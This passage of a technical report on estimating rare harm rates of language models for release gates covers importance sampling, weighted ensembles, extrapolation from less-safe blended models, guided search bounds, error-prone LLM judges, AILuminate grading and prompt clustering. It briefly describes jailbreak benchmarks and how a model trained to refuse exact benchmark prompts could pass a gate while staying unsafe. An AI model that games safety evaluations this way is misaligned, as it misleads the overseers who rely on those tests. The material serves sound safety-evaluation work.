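Their own method retrains the altered model step by step, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They tested it on more than 300 events in two small models, mostly the appearance of a given word in the output. They could calculate the true probability of such events precisely, which let them check estimates down to one in a billion. For the rarest events in the smaller model, estimates from 128 outputs were usually within a factor of about 15. Training took another 38,400 outputs per event, but for events rarer than one in 10 million the method still needed over 800 times less computing than plain sampling. That advantage fell to a factor of 11 at best when three words had to appear in any order, and the probability of harmful output is harder still to estimate because harm can be worded in countless ways.

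Liu and colleagues compared the importance sampling from *Estimating Tail Risks* with their own method, weighted ensemble, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Weighted ensemble samples only from the original model. It generates many answers in parallel, pauses at intervals, copies the partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm and drops some of the others. Copies share the weight of the answer they came from, so the estimate stays right on average. Each method used 1,024 samples per run, and the table shows averages over five runs.

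| Harm category | 10,000 plain samples | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Importance sampling estimates were off by 31% to 129%, and two of them underestimated the harm rate. This was partly due to the altered model. On disinformation, it produced harm in 2.3% of samples, no more often than the original, so sampling from it gave no advantage. Harm rates of 2% to 4% also aren't rare, and for the first two categories, plain sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by less than 10%.

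A second experiment used a small story-writing model with a harm probability of about 1.2 in 100,000. Estimates from single runs of importance sampling had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, compared with 2.0 for the best weighted ensemble. By the binomial formula, plain sampling with the same budget would have had a standard deviation of 2.9. Importance sampling was therefore less precise than plain sampling, while the best weighted ensemble needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision.

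Importance sampling can also be inaccurate if the definition of harm widens after the test, because an altered model tuned to the old definition may hardly ever produce the newly included outputs. When Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which a story counted as toxic and reused the old samples, importance sampling underestimated the new rate by 58%. Most versions of weighted ensemble were off by no more than about 2%. A developer who revises a harm policy should therefore build and sample a new altered model.

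### Extrapolating from less safe versions

Instead of correcting for the alteration, a tester can vary its strength and watch how the harm rate changes. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, a post from May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri blend the small model Qwen 3 4B with a version that rarely refuses. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The blend averages the two models' logits:

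$$\ell_\alpha=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{original}}+(1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{altered}}$$

The blend is the original model at α = 1 and the altered one at α = 0. The tester starts near the original and lowers α in steps of 0.05, sampling 10 outputs at each step, until at least half are harmful. The tester then raises α back towards 1, sampling up to 100 outputs per step, and stops when a step produces no harmful outputs. Pernice and Aranguri observed that the logarithm of the harm rate is roughly linear in α while the rate is below 50%. They fit a line to this relationship and extend it to α = 1 to estimate the original model's harm rate.

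For example, if 10 of 100 outputs are harmful at α = 0.5 and 1 of 100 at α = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, and the estimate at α = 1 is 0.03%. With one more harmful output at α = 0.7, the estimate would be 0.18%, nearly six times as high. More steps make the line steadier, but the last ones always have only a few harmful outputs. Dropping steps without harmful outputs also biases the estimate upward, which makes the model look less safe than it is. A step with a true rate of 0.5% enters the fit only if at least one of its 100 outputs is harmful, so it enters as 1% or more.

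The "30×" in the title describes how well the method sorts prompts. The researchers took HarmBench prompts that had produced no harm in 100 outputs and tried to identify which would produce harm in 100,000. The method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling with up to 30 times as many outputs. This comparison doesn't measure the error in the estimated rates, because a method that overstated every rate tenfold would sort the prompts equally well. The method also beat importance sampling, but the version tested sampled directly from the altered model, without the tuning in *Estimating Tail Risks*.

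The method gives an estimate without a bound, and the estimate depends entirely on the line staying straight where nobody has measured it. A tester can check this on prompts whose harm rate in the original model is high enough to measure, perhaps 0.1% to 1%, by hiding the measurements near α = 1 and predicting them from the rest. The method is useful for gates because it works with any pass/fail result, so a tester could apply it to the failure rate of a whole benchmark or of a long conversation.

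### Guaranteed lower bounds from a guided search

Nazeri and colleagues avoid both sampling error and extrapolation. They treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token, the unit of text a model produces. A branch's probability is the product of the probabilities along it. If a model starts with a certain token 1% of the time, follows it with a second 2% of the time, and then completes a harmful phrase with a third 50% of the time, the branch's probability is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01%.

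The search repeatedly extends the most promising branch, judged by its probability and by how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for known harmful answers. When a branch becomes harmful, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it. The total is a lower bound on the prompt's harm probability because the counted branches don't overlap and the search may miss other harmful ones. Choosing branches poorly can lower the bound but can't make it invalid, and searching longer can only raise it.

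For one prompt to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a search that used 1,000 tokens found a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful answer. Plain sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful answers, which gave an exact confidence interval of 0% to 5.2%. The true probability could therefore lie anywhere between the search's lower bound and 5.2%, a range of five orders of magnitude. The lower bound holds only for the chosen sampling settings, and it fell to 4 in 10¹⁹ when the temperature was 0.2 instead of 1.0.

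The guarantee assumes that an answer, once harmful, stays harmful whatever follows. This is true by definition when any answer containing a forbidden keyword counts as harmful, as in three of the four published experiments. It may be false when a judge reads the whole answer and accepts a later correction. A tester can check by letting the model finish the harmful beginnings many times and counting how many complete answers the judge still labels harmful.

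A lower bound can show that a model exceeds a harm-rate limit, but not that it meets one. If a gate averages over a fixed list of 1,000 equally weighted prompts, a lower bound of 2% on one prompt proves an overall rate of at least 0.002%, which is enough to fail a limit of 0.001%. A lower bound of zero doesn't rule out any harm rate. In principle, the same tree also gives an upper bound, which is 100% minus the total probability of all complete harmless answers found. Getting that bound below 1% would require finding harmless answers with a total probability above 99%, which is infeasible for all but the shortest answers.

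### What a gate can do with the results

None of the four methods, as published, yields an upper bound with a finite-sample guarantee, and more computing won't fix this. Suppose a tester draws n outputs from the original model and any number from altered versions, but the altered versions never give one type of harmful answer. Only the n original outputs can reveal that type, and if its probability is below about 3/n, there is a more than 5% chance that none of them contains it. A 95% upper bound that is valid for every possible model therefore can't go below about 3/n, which is the rule-of-three bound for plain sampling. To claim a lower rate, a developer has to assume something about the outputs nobody has seen.

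Failing a model takes fewer assumptions than passing one. Importance sampling and weighted ensemble give estimates that are never negative and average no more than the true rate. At most 5% of tests can therefore give an estimate 20 or more times the true rate, because otherwise the average would be too high (Markov's inequality). Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower confidence bound, provided the tester finalizes the altered model before drawing the samples. With a limit of one in a million, an estimate of 20 in a million or more fails the model. The bound remains valid if the altered model misses some kinds of harm, because that only lowers the estimate.

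To pass a model, a developer could require the estimated harm rate to be well below the limit and justify the margin with the method's past accuracy. Suppose the margin is a factor of ten. If the method is tested on 59 randomly chosen prompts with known harm rates and never underestimates by more than a factor of ten, the tester can be 95% confident that larger underestimates occur on fewer than 5% of similar prompts. This result may not apply to prompts where harm is rare, which is where the method is needed, because plain sampling can establish the true rate only where harm is fairly common. The word events that Yang and colleagues used allow the method to be checked at rates as low as one in a billion, but they are a simpler kind of event than harm.

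The choice of method should also depend on which error is worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating how often very small models choose a given word when the inputs are random. The paper's own method, which had less bias, often did better when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more. The older method could therefore be the better choice for a gate meant to prevent false passes, even though its estimates are less accurate. In the same tests, some methods often returned exactly zero for the rarest events because the search never found one. A zero would meet any limit, so it should count as inconclusive.

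These methods are most useful before the verdict, for choosing which prompts to sample directly. A tester could rank thousands of prompts by estimated risk, as Pernice and Aranguri do, and then draw 100,000 ordinary outputs from the few ranked highest. Any harmful outputs are direct evidence, even if the ranking is flawed. But because the prompts were chosen for their risk, the frequency of harmful outputs isn't the harm rate for the whole distribution.

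An outside auditor may not be able to run most of this, because making the altered models requires the original's weights and the guided search requires its internal activations. If the developer does the work alone, it chooses the altered model, the steps in the fit and the number of prompts, and each choice can change the estimate by more than a factor of ten. The developer should therefore fix these choices in advance, like a gate's other settings, and publish the accuracy checks with the estimate.

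## When the judge that labels outputs makes mistakes

The sample sizes and bounds so far assume that every label is correct. But tests with thousands of outputs usually rely on an automated judge, which sometimes misses a harmful output or flags a harmless one.

### From the true rate to the flagged rate

The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Suppose the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 1%, and a model with a true harm rate of 2% produces 10,000 outputs. On average, the judge flags 180 of the 200 harmful outputs and 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones. That makes 278 in total, a flagged rate of 2.78%. For a true harm rate p, the flagged rate f is

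$$f=\text{TPR}\times p+\text{FPR}\times(1-p)=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times p$$

For this judge, the flagged rate equals the true rate only when the true rate is 9.1%, because misses and false alarms then cancel out. At lower true rates the flagged rate is too high, and at 0.1% it is nearly eleven times the true rate. A developer who checks the judge on a test set with about 9% harmful outputs would get the right overall rate and might conclude that the judge is accurate. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of language models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled and shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

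The table shows how often three models pass the running gate, which requires 299 outputs without a flag.

| Judge | Never harmful | True rate 0.1% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 100% | 74% | 5% |
| TPR 80%, FPR 0% | 100% | 79% | 9% |
| TPR 100%, FPR 1% | 5% | 4% | 0.2% |
| TPR 90%, FPR 0.1% | 74% | 57% | 5% |

A judge's mistakes can make a model pass when it should fail, or fail when it should pass. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful outputs, a model whose harm rate is right at the threshold is nearly twice as likely to pass. If it flags 1% of harmless outputs, a model that is never harmful has a 95% chance of failing.

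### Why low limits need a very accurate judge

A tester who knows both error rates can convert the limit into a flagged rate. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, a limit of 0.1% becomes 1% + 0.89 × 0.1% = 1.089%. The judge flags 1% of the outputs of a model that is never harmful, so the gate has to tell 1.089% from 1%. For a 5% false-pass risk and 80% power, the normal approximation gives

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01089\times0.98911}+0.842\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}}{0.00089}\right)^2\approx 82{,}000$$

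With a perfect judge, 2,995 outputs would be enough, and the harmless model would always pass. If the safe model's harm rate is 0.05% instead of zero, the test needs about 332,000 labels from the imperfect judge, compared with about 20,000 from a perfect one.

False alarms are the main reason so many labels are needed. Raising the TPR to 100% would reduce the 82,000 labels to about 66,000, while cutting the FPR to 0.1% would reduce them to about 12,000.

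One way to cut false alarms is to count a flag only if two judges agree, as Feng and colleagues did in one experiment. If two such judges' mistakes were independent, their joint FPR would be 0.01% and their joint TPR 81%, and about 5,200 outputs would be enough. Judges built on similar language models probably share many of their mistakes, so more outputs would be needed in practice.

### Correcting the measured rate

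Solving the flagged-rate equation for p gives a corrected estimate of the harm rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{f-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper. If the judge in the example flags 1.5% of outputs, the corrected harm rate is 0.5 / 89 = 0.56%. But if the judge's FPR is really 1.4%, the corrected rate is 0.11%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge barely distinguishes harmful outputs from harmless ones, because the formula divides by TPR − FPR.

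The judge's error rates are estimated from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. In the recommendation audit, one dataset had only three labels for estimating how often the judge wrongly flagged an item, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. A negative estimate is below any limit, so a gate that compared the corrected rate directly with the limit would pass such a model.

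A larger calibration set still leaves a lot of uncertainty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of 94 other pairs as similar, so its estimated FPR is 3.2%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.7% to 9%. The paper accounts for this uncertainty by redrawing the judge's error rates and the sample of papers 10,000 times. But if a judge produces no false positives in the calibration set, every redraw gives an FPR of zero.

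*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes choosing the numbers of harmful and harmless calibration cases that make the final interval as short as possible. For the judge above and a 0.1% limit, the best mix is roughly 330 harmless outputs for every harmful one. The ratio is this high because an error of one percentage point in the FPR moves the converted limit by about one point, while the same error in the TPR moves it by only a thousandth of a point.

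### A test that allows for the judge's errors

Feng and colleagues adapted the demonstration rule to imperfect judges. People label a small random sample of outputs, with m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless, and the judge labels the same outputs. The tester uses this calibration set to estimate the TPR and FPR and converts the limit p_L into a flagged rate f_L. The judge then labels a much larger sample of n outputs, and the model passes if the flagged share is below

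$$c=f_L-1.645\sqrt{\frac{f_L(1-f_L)}{n}+p_L^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}+(1-p_L)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}$$

The first term under the square root accounts for random variation in the large sample. The other two account for uncertainty about the TPR and the FPR, so a smaller calibration set makes the test stricter.

Suppose the limit is a 25% harm rate, the judge labels 10,000 outputs, and people label a calibration set of 100. The judge flags 18 of the 20 harmful outputs in the calibration set and 4 of the 80 harmless ones. At those error rates, the judge would flag 26.25% of outputs from a model exactly at the limit. To pass, a model must have a flagged rate below 22.1%, which corresponds to a harm rate of 20.1%. With the 100 human labels alone, the measured harm rate would have to be below 17.9%, so the judge makes it somewhat easier for a safe model to pass.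 If the tester knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would correspond to a harm rate of 24.1%. Feng and colleagues call the difference between 24.1% and 20.1% the "oracle gap". More judge labels would hardly narrow it, because 97% of the variance in this example comes from the calibration set.

The simulations used the same limit and sample sizes, with 1,000 repetitions. The test kept false passes below 5% even when the judge flagged most harmless outputs. When the judge had a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, the test passed far more safe models than a test using only human labels, but this advantage disappeared at an FPR of 50%.

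The experiments on real data covered three datasets. Jigsaw and Hate Speech are collections of online comments. The models tested on them were small toxicity classifiers, and a failure was a wrong classification. For SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe answer from the chat model Alpaca-7B. The judges were open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The results broadly matched the simulations. The test controlled false passes, and with good judges it was more powerful than a test using human labels alone.

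Four worked examples from Hate Speech show how unreliable a small calibration set can be. They use the same judge and the same classifier, which was wrong on 41% of comments, but each has a different sample of 25 human labels. The judge's estimated false positive rate was 0%, 7.7%, 15.8% or 52.9%, depending on the sample. With the highest estimate, a 30% limit on the classifier's error rate became a 67% limit on the share of comments the judge could flag. The judge flagged 44.7%, so the classifier passed even though its error rate was above the 30% limit.

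These failure rates are far higher than the harm rates most safety gates are concerned with. For large samples, Feng and colleagues show that adding the judge gives more power than human labels alone only if

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2>\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\left[p_L^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{p}+(1-p_L)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-p}\right]$$

where p is the model's true harm rate. With a limit of 0.1%, a true rate of 0.05%, a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, the left side is 0.79 and the right side is about 20. The judge would need an FPR below about 0.02% to be worth using in this test.

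Suppose the judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% and the harm limit is 0.1%. To pass a harmless model 80% of the time, a tester would need about 77,000 human-labelled harmless outputs to estimate the FPR precisely enough, even with unlimited judge labels. If people labelled the model's outputs directly, the test would need 2,995 labels.

A developer could spread the calibration work over many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this is possible in principle, provided the judge's error rates stay the same from one model to the next. At a 0.1% limit, they would have to stay almost identical. If the FPR is 1% on one model's outputs and 1.1% on the next model's, that 0.1-point change is larger than the 0.089-point gap between a harmless model and one at the limit.

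### Whether the 5% guarantee holds in small samples

Feng and colleagues describe their control of false passes as "finite-sample". Under their theorem, the probability of a false pass is at most 5% plus an error term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, 1/√m₁ and 1/√m₀. This bound holds at every sample size, but the theorem doesn't specify how large the error term is, so it guarantees 5% only as all three numbers grow without limit. When harm is rare, m₁, the number of harmful outputs in the calibration set, grows very slowly.

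The actual chance of a false pass can be several times higher than the intended 5%. Suppose the limit is 1%, the model's true harm rate is exactly 1%, and the judge raises no false alarms but misses one harmful output in five. A calibration set of 500 outputs contains about five harmful ones, and the judge has a 33% chance of catching all five. If it does, the estimated TPR is 100% and both calibration terms in the margin are zero. With 100,000 judge labels, the model then passes if the judge flags less than 0.95% of its outputs. The judge flags about 0.8%, so the model almost always passes in this case, and the overall chance of a false pass is about 33%.

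The cause is the normal approximation, which gives a TPR of 100% with no uncertainty when the judge catches five outputs out of five. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be imprecise for rare failures or very small calibration sets, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. The exact 95% lower bound on the TPR for five out of five is 55%, which would have kept this model from passing.

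They also tried restricting the error rates to a range the tester already believes in, such as a TPR of at least 80%. This made safe models more likely to pass, especially with fewer than 50 human labels. But if the judge is worse than the assumed range, the test can pass too many unsafe models, so a developer shouldn't choose the range without evidence. The tester should also choose the judge using separate data, because picking the one that looks best on the calibration set makes its error rates look too low.

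### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines human and judge labels without estimating the TPR or FPR. It starts from the harm rate that people find in a small random sample and adjusts it for how unusual that sample looks to the judge:

$$\hat p=h+\lambda\,(f_{\text{large}}-f_{\text{small}})$$

Here h is the share of the small sample that people label harmful, and the two f's are the shares of the large and small samples that the judge flags. Suppose people label 1.2% of 1,000 outputs harmful, and the judge flags 2.0% of the same outputs but 1.8% of 50,000 others. The small sample probably contains slightly more harm than usual, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 1.0%.

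The original method fixes λ at 1. PPI++, a refinement, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered methods usually passed more safe models than their own test, especially with poor judges. They prefer their own test because it shows how the judge errs and helps a tester choose a better judge. Unlike their test, prediction-powered inference needs human labels on outputs from the model under test, so a calibration set from another model can't replace them.

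The gain also depends on how common harm is. With a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 1% and unlimited judge labels, PPI++ makes each human label worth about 5.0 labels at a harm rate of 10%, 1.7 at 1% and 1.08 at 0.1%. At the lowest rate, nearly all flags are false alarms, so they do little to identify the harmful outputs.

PPI++ also has the same weakness as the textbook normal interval. If people find no harmful output in the small sample, the version that Feng and colleagues tested sets λ to zero, and both the estimate and its standard error are zero. The model would then pass at any limit, however few outputs people had labelled.

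### Human review of flagged outputs

A simpler approach is to have people check every flagged output and discard the false alarms. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the confirmed rate is TPR × p. With the judge in the example, a model at the 0.1% limit has a confirmed rate of 0.09%, and a harmless model has a confirmed rate of zero. If the tester knows that the TPR is 90%, 3,328 outputs without a confirmed harm are enough, compared with the 82,000 labels the same judge needed without review. For a harmless model, people would have to review only about 33 of the 3,328 outputs.

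Reviewing flagged outputs can't recover the harmful ones the judge missed, so the tester still needs evidence about the judge's true positive rate (TPR). Suppose the judge flags 95 of 100 outputs known to be harmful. The exact 97.5% lower bound on its TPR is 88.7%, so a harm rate at the 0.1% limit would give a confirmed rate of at least 0.0887%. If the tester also uses a 97.5% upper bound on the confirmed rate, the model needs 4,157 outputs with no confirmed harm to pass. Each bound is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance of a false pass is at most 5%. This guarantee doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

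The hard part is finding 100 suitable harmful outputs, because a model near the limit produces only one per 1,000 prompts. Searching its unflagged outputs for misses is even less productive, since a judge with a TPR of 90% would miss about one harmful output per 10,000 prompts. Harmful outputs are easier to get from older or deliberately weakened models, but they may be more blatant than a newer model's. The judge would then look better than it is, and the gate would pass too many unsafe models.

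The judge's verdicts can also influence reviewers. In the recommendation audit, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases reviewers towards agreeing with it. The same problem arises when reviewers know that the judge flagged every output they see. Hiding the verdicts and mixing in unflagged outputs would reduce this bias.

### Evaluator error in AILuminate

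Judge errors can inflate a product's published grade on the MLCommons benchmark AILuminate. The benchmark's judge is an ensemble of language models, some fine-tuned for the task and others only given instructions. Three people labelled each response in the fine-tuning data, and the majority label was used. MLCommons keeps the composition of the ensemble secret so that developers can't use the same ensemble as a filter. A product that blocked every response the judge would flag would get a perfect score, even though the harmful responses the judge misses would still reach users.

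According to *AILuminate*, evaluator error is the largest source of error its developers have observed. They designed the evaluator ensemble to miss as few violations as possible, so it often flags harmless responses. This is a reasonable way to avoid false passes, but it makes the top grade very hard to reach. That grade allows at most 0.1% violating responses, or 12 flags in 12,000. With a false positive rate of 1%, a system that is never harmful would get about 120 flags. To earn the top grade 95% of the time, it would need a judge with a false positive rate of about 0.06% or less.

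No system received the top grade in version 1.0, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. The grades alone can't show how much harmful responses and the judge's false alarms each contributed to the missing top grades.

*AILuminate* uses the judge's two error rates to calculate upper and lower limits for each score. It charts the resulting error band and warns that the band can span several grades. It also says that the band widens for less safe systems because false alarms are much more common than misses. By the flagged-rate formula, however, a less safe system has fewer harmless responses and therefore slightly fewer false alarms. The explanation works only if the judge is more likely to flag a harmless response from a less safe system than one from a safer system.

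The lower four grades depend on the ratio of a system's score to a reference system's score. False alarms add a similar amount to both scores and pull this ratio towards 1, so the judge's bias can still change the grade, although *AILuminate* argues that it has much less impact because it affects both scores. Suppose the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 1% and the reference system has a true rate of 2%. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, a quarter of the reference rate, should get a "Very Good", but the flagged rates are 1.445% and 2.78%, a ratio of 0.52, so it gets only a "Good". A system with a true rate of 8%, four times the reference rate, should get a "Poor", but its flagged ratio is 2.9, so it gets a "Fair".

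MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the impact of false judgements. More prompts reduce the random variation in the share of harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags, but not the average share. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% will flag about 1% of a harmless system's responses however many prompts there are.

MLCommons has published error rates for another evaluator, used in version 0.5 of its benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The evaluator labelled 17.1% of violating responses safe and 29.7% of safe responses unsafe, error rates that MLCommons called not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. At these rates, distinguishing a harmless model from one whose harm rate is at a 0.1% limit would take about 4.6 million labels. The official AILuminate grades come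 from a different evaluator, an ensemble that could be considerably more or less accurate.

In June 2026, MLCommons still listed the AILuminate safety benchmark as version 1.0, with the same requirement for the top grade. The newer *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from October, reports an unsafe-response rate of 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them. If the first figure is the share of responses the evaluator flagged, its average false positive rate on those responses was at most 11.08%, because a judge better than chance flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, so its overall flag rate is at least its false positive rate.

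Some systems in that benchmark appeared equally safe or even safer under attack. MLCommons plans to investigate these results with version 1.1, which is to have a better evaluator and a larger, more carefully checked set of human labels. If MLCommons publishes the evaluator's error counts for each system, readers could check whether the FPR is stable enough across systems to use in correcting the scores.

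## Related prompts, repeated samples and unrepresentative test sets

A bound computed from 1,000 prompts assumes that the prompts are independent and drawn from the distribution the gate covers. Test sets often meet neither condition. Suppose a developer writes 40 templates, one of which presents a request as a scene in a novel, and fills each with 25 topics. If the novel framing gets the model to give harmful instructions on one topic, it will probably work on others too. The 25 outputs from that template therefore provide less information about the overall harm rate than 25 unrelated outputs would.

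### The design effect

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation ρ, which here is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. At ρ = 0 the outcomes are uncorrelated, and at ρ = 1 all 25 prompts in a template have the same outcome. If the harm rate is 1% and ρ is 0.1, the chance that a prompt produces a harmful output rises from 1% to 10.9% when we know that another prompt from its template produced one.

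For n prompts in templates of m prompts each, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The fraction is the variance for n independent prompts. The factor in brackets, the design effect, arises because every output shares a template with m − 1 others, and each of these adds a covariance of ρ × p(1 − p).

With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 1,000 prompts therefore give the same variance as 1,000 / 3.4 ≈ 294 independent prompts. This effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one and slightly below the 299 prompts of the running gate.

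Adding prompts to the same templates helps very little. With 100,000 prompts from the 40 templates, the effective sample size is 399, and it can never exceed 40 / 0.1 = 400. If the developer instead spreads the original 1,000 prompts over 500 templates, with two in each, the effective sample size is 909.

### Why the effective sample size doesn't belong in the exact bound

Using 294 in place of 1,000 in the exact formula does not give an exact bound. The design effect only matches the variance of the measured rate, while the exact bound for a clean test depends on the probability of seeing no harm. Two models can have the same harm rate and the same ρ but different chances of a clean test. The substitution can also produce fractional counts, which are impossible in a binomial test. For example, five harmful outputs in 1,000 would become about 1.5 in 294.

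The beta-binomial model describes the clustering directly. Each template has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and the outputs within a template are independent at that rate. The parameters are a = p(1/ρ − 1) and b = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1), and the probability that a template of m prompts produces no harm is

$$P_0=\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}$$

For a harm rate of 1%, ρ = 0.1 and 25 prompts per template, P₀ is 0.884. All 40 templates are clean with probability 0.884⁴⁰, or 0.7%. The upper bound after a clean test is the harm rate p at which this probability is 5%. The table shows the results for 1,000 harmless outputs from 40 templates.

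| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from the effective sample size | Beta-binomial bound | Chance that a 1% model gives a clean test (beta-binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | under 0.01% |
| 0.02 | 676 | 0.44% | 0.37% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 294 | 1.01% | 0.61% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 77 | 3.8% | 2.0% | 22% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% | 67% |

If the tester knows that ρ = 0.1, the shortcut is too strict, because it fails a model that the beta-binomial model would pass comfortably. The bigger problem is that the tester usually doesn't know ρ. After a clean test, every template has the same result, and the data fit ρ = 0 just as well as ρ = 0.5. A tester who assumes 0.1 when the true value is 0.5 would expect a model at the 1% limit to pass less than once in a hundred tests, but it would pass about once in five. The beta-binomial model also needs a value of ρ from another source,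 such as an older model that produced more harm on the same templates, and the new model's harmful responses may cluster differently.

Evaluators can avoid ρ altogether by counting templates instead of prompts. A template fails if any of its outputs is harmful. The share of harmful outputs can't be higher than the share of templates that would fail, so an upper bound on the second also applies to the first. Forty clean templates give a bound of 7.2%, whatever ρ is, and 299 clean templates satisfy a 1% limit. The drawback is that a single harmful output makes the whole template count as a failure. This method also needs templates drawn independently from the population of interest, and a list that one developer wrote quickly probably doesn't meet that requirement.

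### Harm per prompt and harm per response

Repeated responses to the same prompt also form a cluster, with the prompt taking the place of the template. If a tester draws five responses to each of 328 prompts and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 1,640 responses give about as much information as 547 independent ones.

Anthropic used this design for the 2023 Claude 2 result discussed earlier, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to harmful output. Calculating the upper bound from 4 in 1,640 responses would give 0.56%, but the 4 is a count of prompts. The earlier bound of 2.8% is for the rate per prompt. If one harmful response was enough to count against a prompt, the rate per response can't be higher than the rate per prompt, so the 2.8% bound holds for both.

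The two rates also describe different risks. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of a harmful response to every prompt, while model B always gives a harmful response to one prompt in 100 and never to the rest. Both have a harm rate of 1% per response. If a user tries each prompt five times, model A produces harm on 4.9% of prompts and model B on 1%. With 100 tries, model A's rate rises to 63% and model B's stays at 1%. Both models would get the same result under a per-response limit, although model A is much worse against an attacker who retries the same prompt. A gate meant to cover such attackers should therefore set its limit per prompt and state the number of tries.

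### A fixed benchmark or the wider population

Clustering matters only if the result is meant to generalize beyond the prompts or templates in the test. If the gate covers only those 40 templates, a tester who samples from all of them has no uncertainty from the choice of templates.

NIST, the US standards institute, makes this distinction for test questions in AI 800-3, a 2026 publication summarised in its *New Report*. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance across the broader population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without specifying which they mean, and the two need different error bars. NIST uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to show that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalized accuracy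 but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly across the broader population of questions.

The same split applies to harm rates. With n prompts and r responses to each, the variances are

$$V_{\text{benchmark}}=\frac{p(1-p)(1-\rho)}{nr},\qquad V_{\text{general}}=V_{\text{benchmark}}+\frac{p(1-p)\,\rho}{n}$$

The extra term comes from the choice of prompts, and drawing more responses doesn't reduce it. With a harm rate of 2%, ρ = 0.4 and 400 prompts with five responses each, the standard error is 0.24 percentage points for the benchmark and 0.50 for the wider population. Fifty responses per prompt would cut the benchmark error to 0.08 but the population error only to 0.45. Doubling the number of prompts, with five responses each, would cut the population error to 0.36 and require 4,000 responses rather than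 20,000.

The benefit of repeated sampling depends on the task. NIST compares two sets of questions on which the models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but some questions were much harder than others. On questions about logical fallacies, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question, so repeated sampling is more useful there. NIST separates these two sources of variation with generalized linear mixed models, which are regressions that give every question its own difficulty. These models give narrower intervals than simple averages but rely on more assumptions. They are difficult to use for rare harms, because a handful of harmful outputs gives little information about the difficulty of hundreds of prompts.

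For a safety gate, the generalized rate is nearly always the relevant one. A developer could bring the benchmark rate to zero by training the model to refuse the exact prompts in the benchmark, and users who worded their requests differently would be no safer. Kaur lists as a separate requirement for any safety evaluation that passing must be evidence that the model has a safety property, not that it has learned to pass.

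### Certifiers that define the prompt distribution

A tester can make the target population explicit by writing it as a program. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) introduces a programming language for this purpose. The tester describes the possible scenarios as a graph, whose nodes might be questions or objects in a street scene and whose edges connect related nodes. The program draws random pieces of the graph and turns each into a prompt. The draws are independent and follow the same distribution, so the tester can apply the Clopper–Pearson interval without correcting for clustering.

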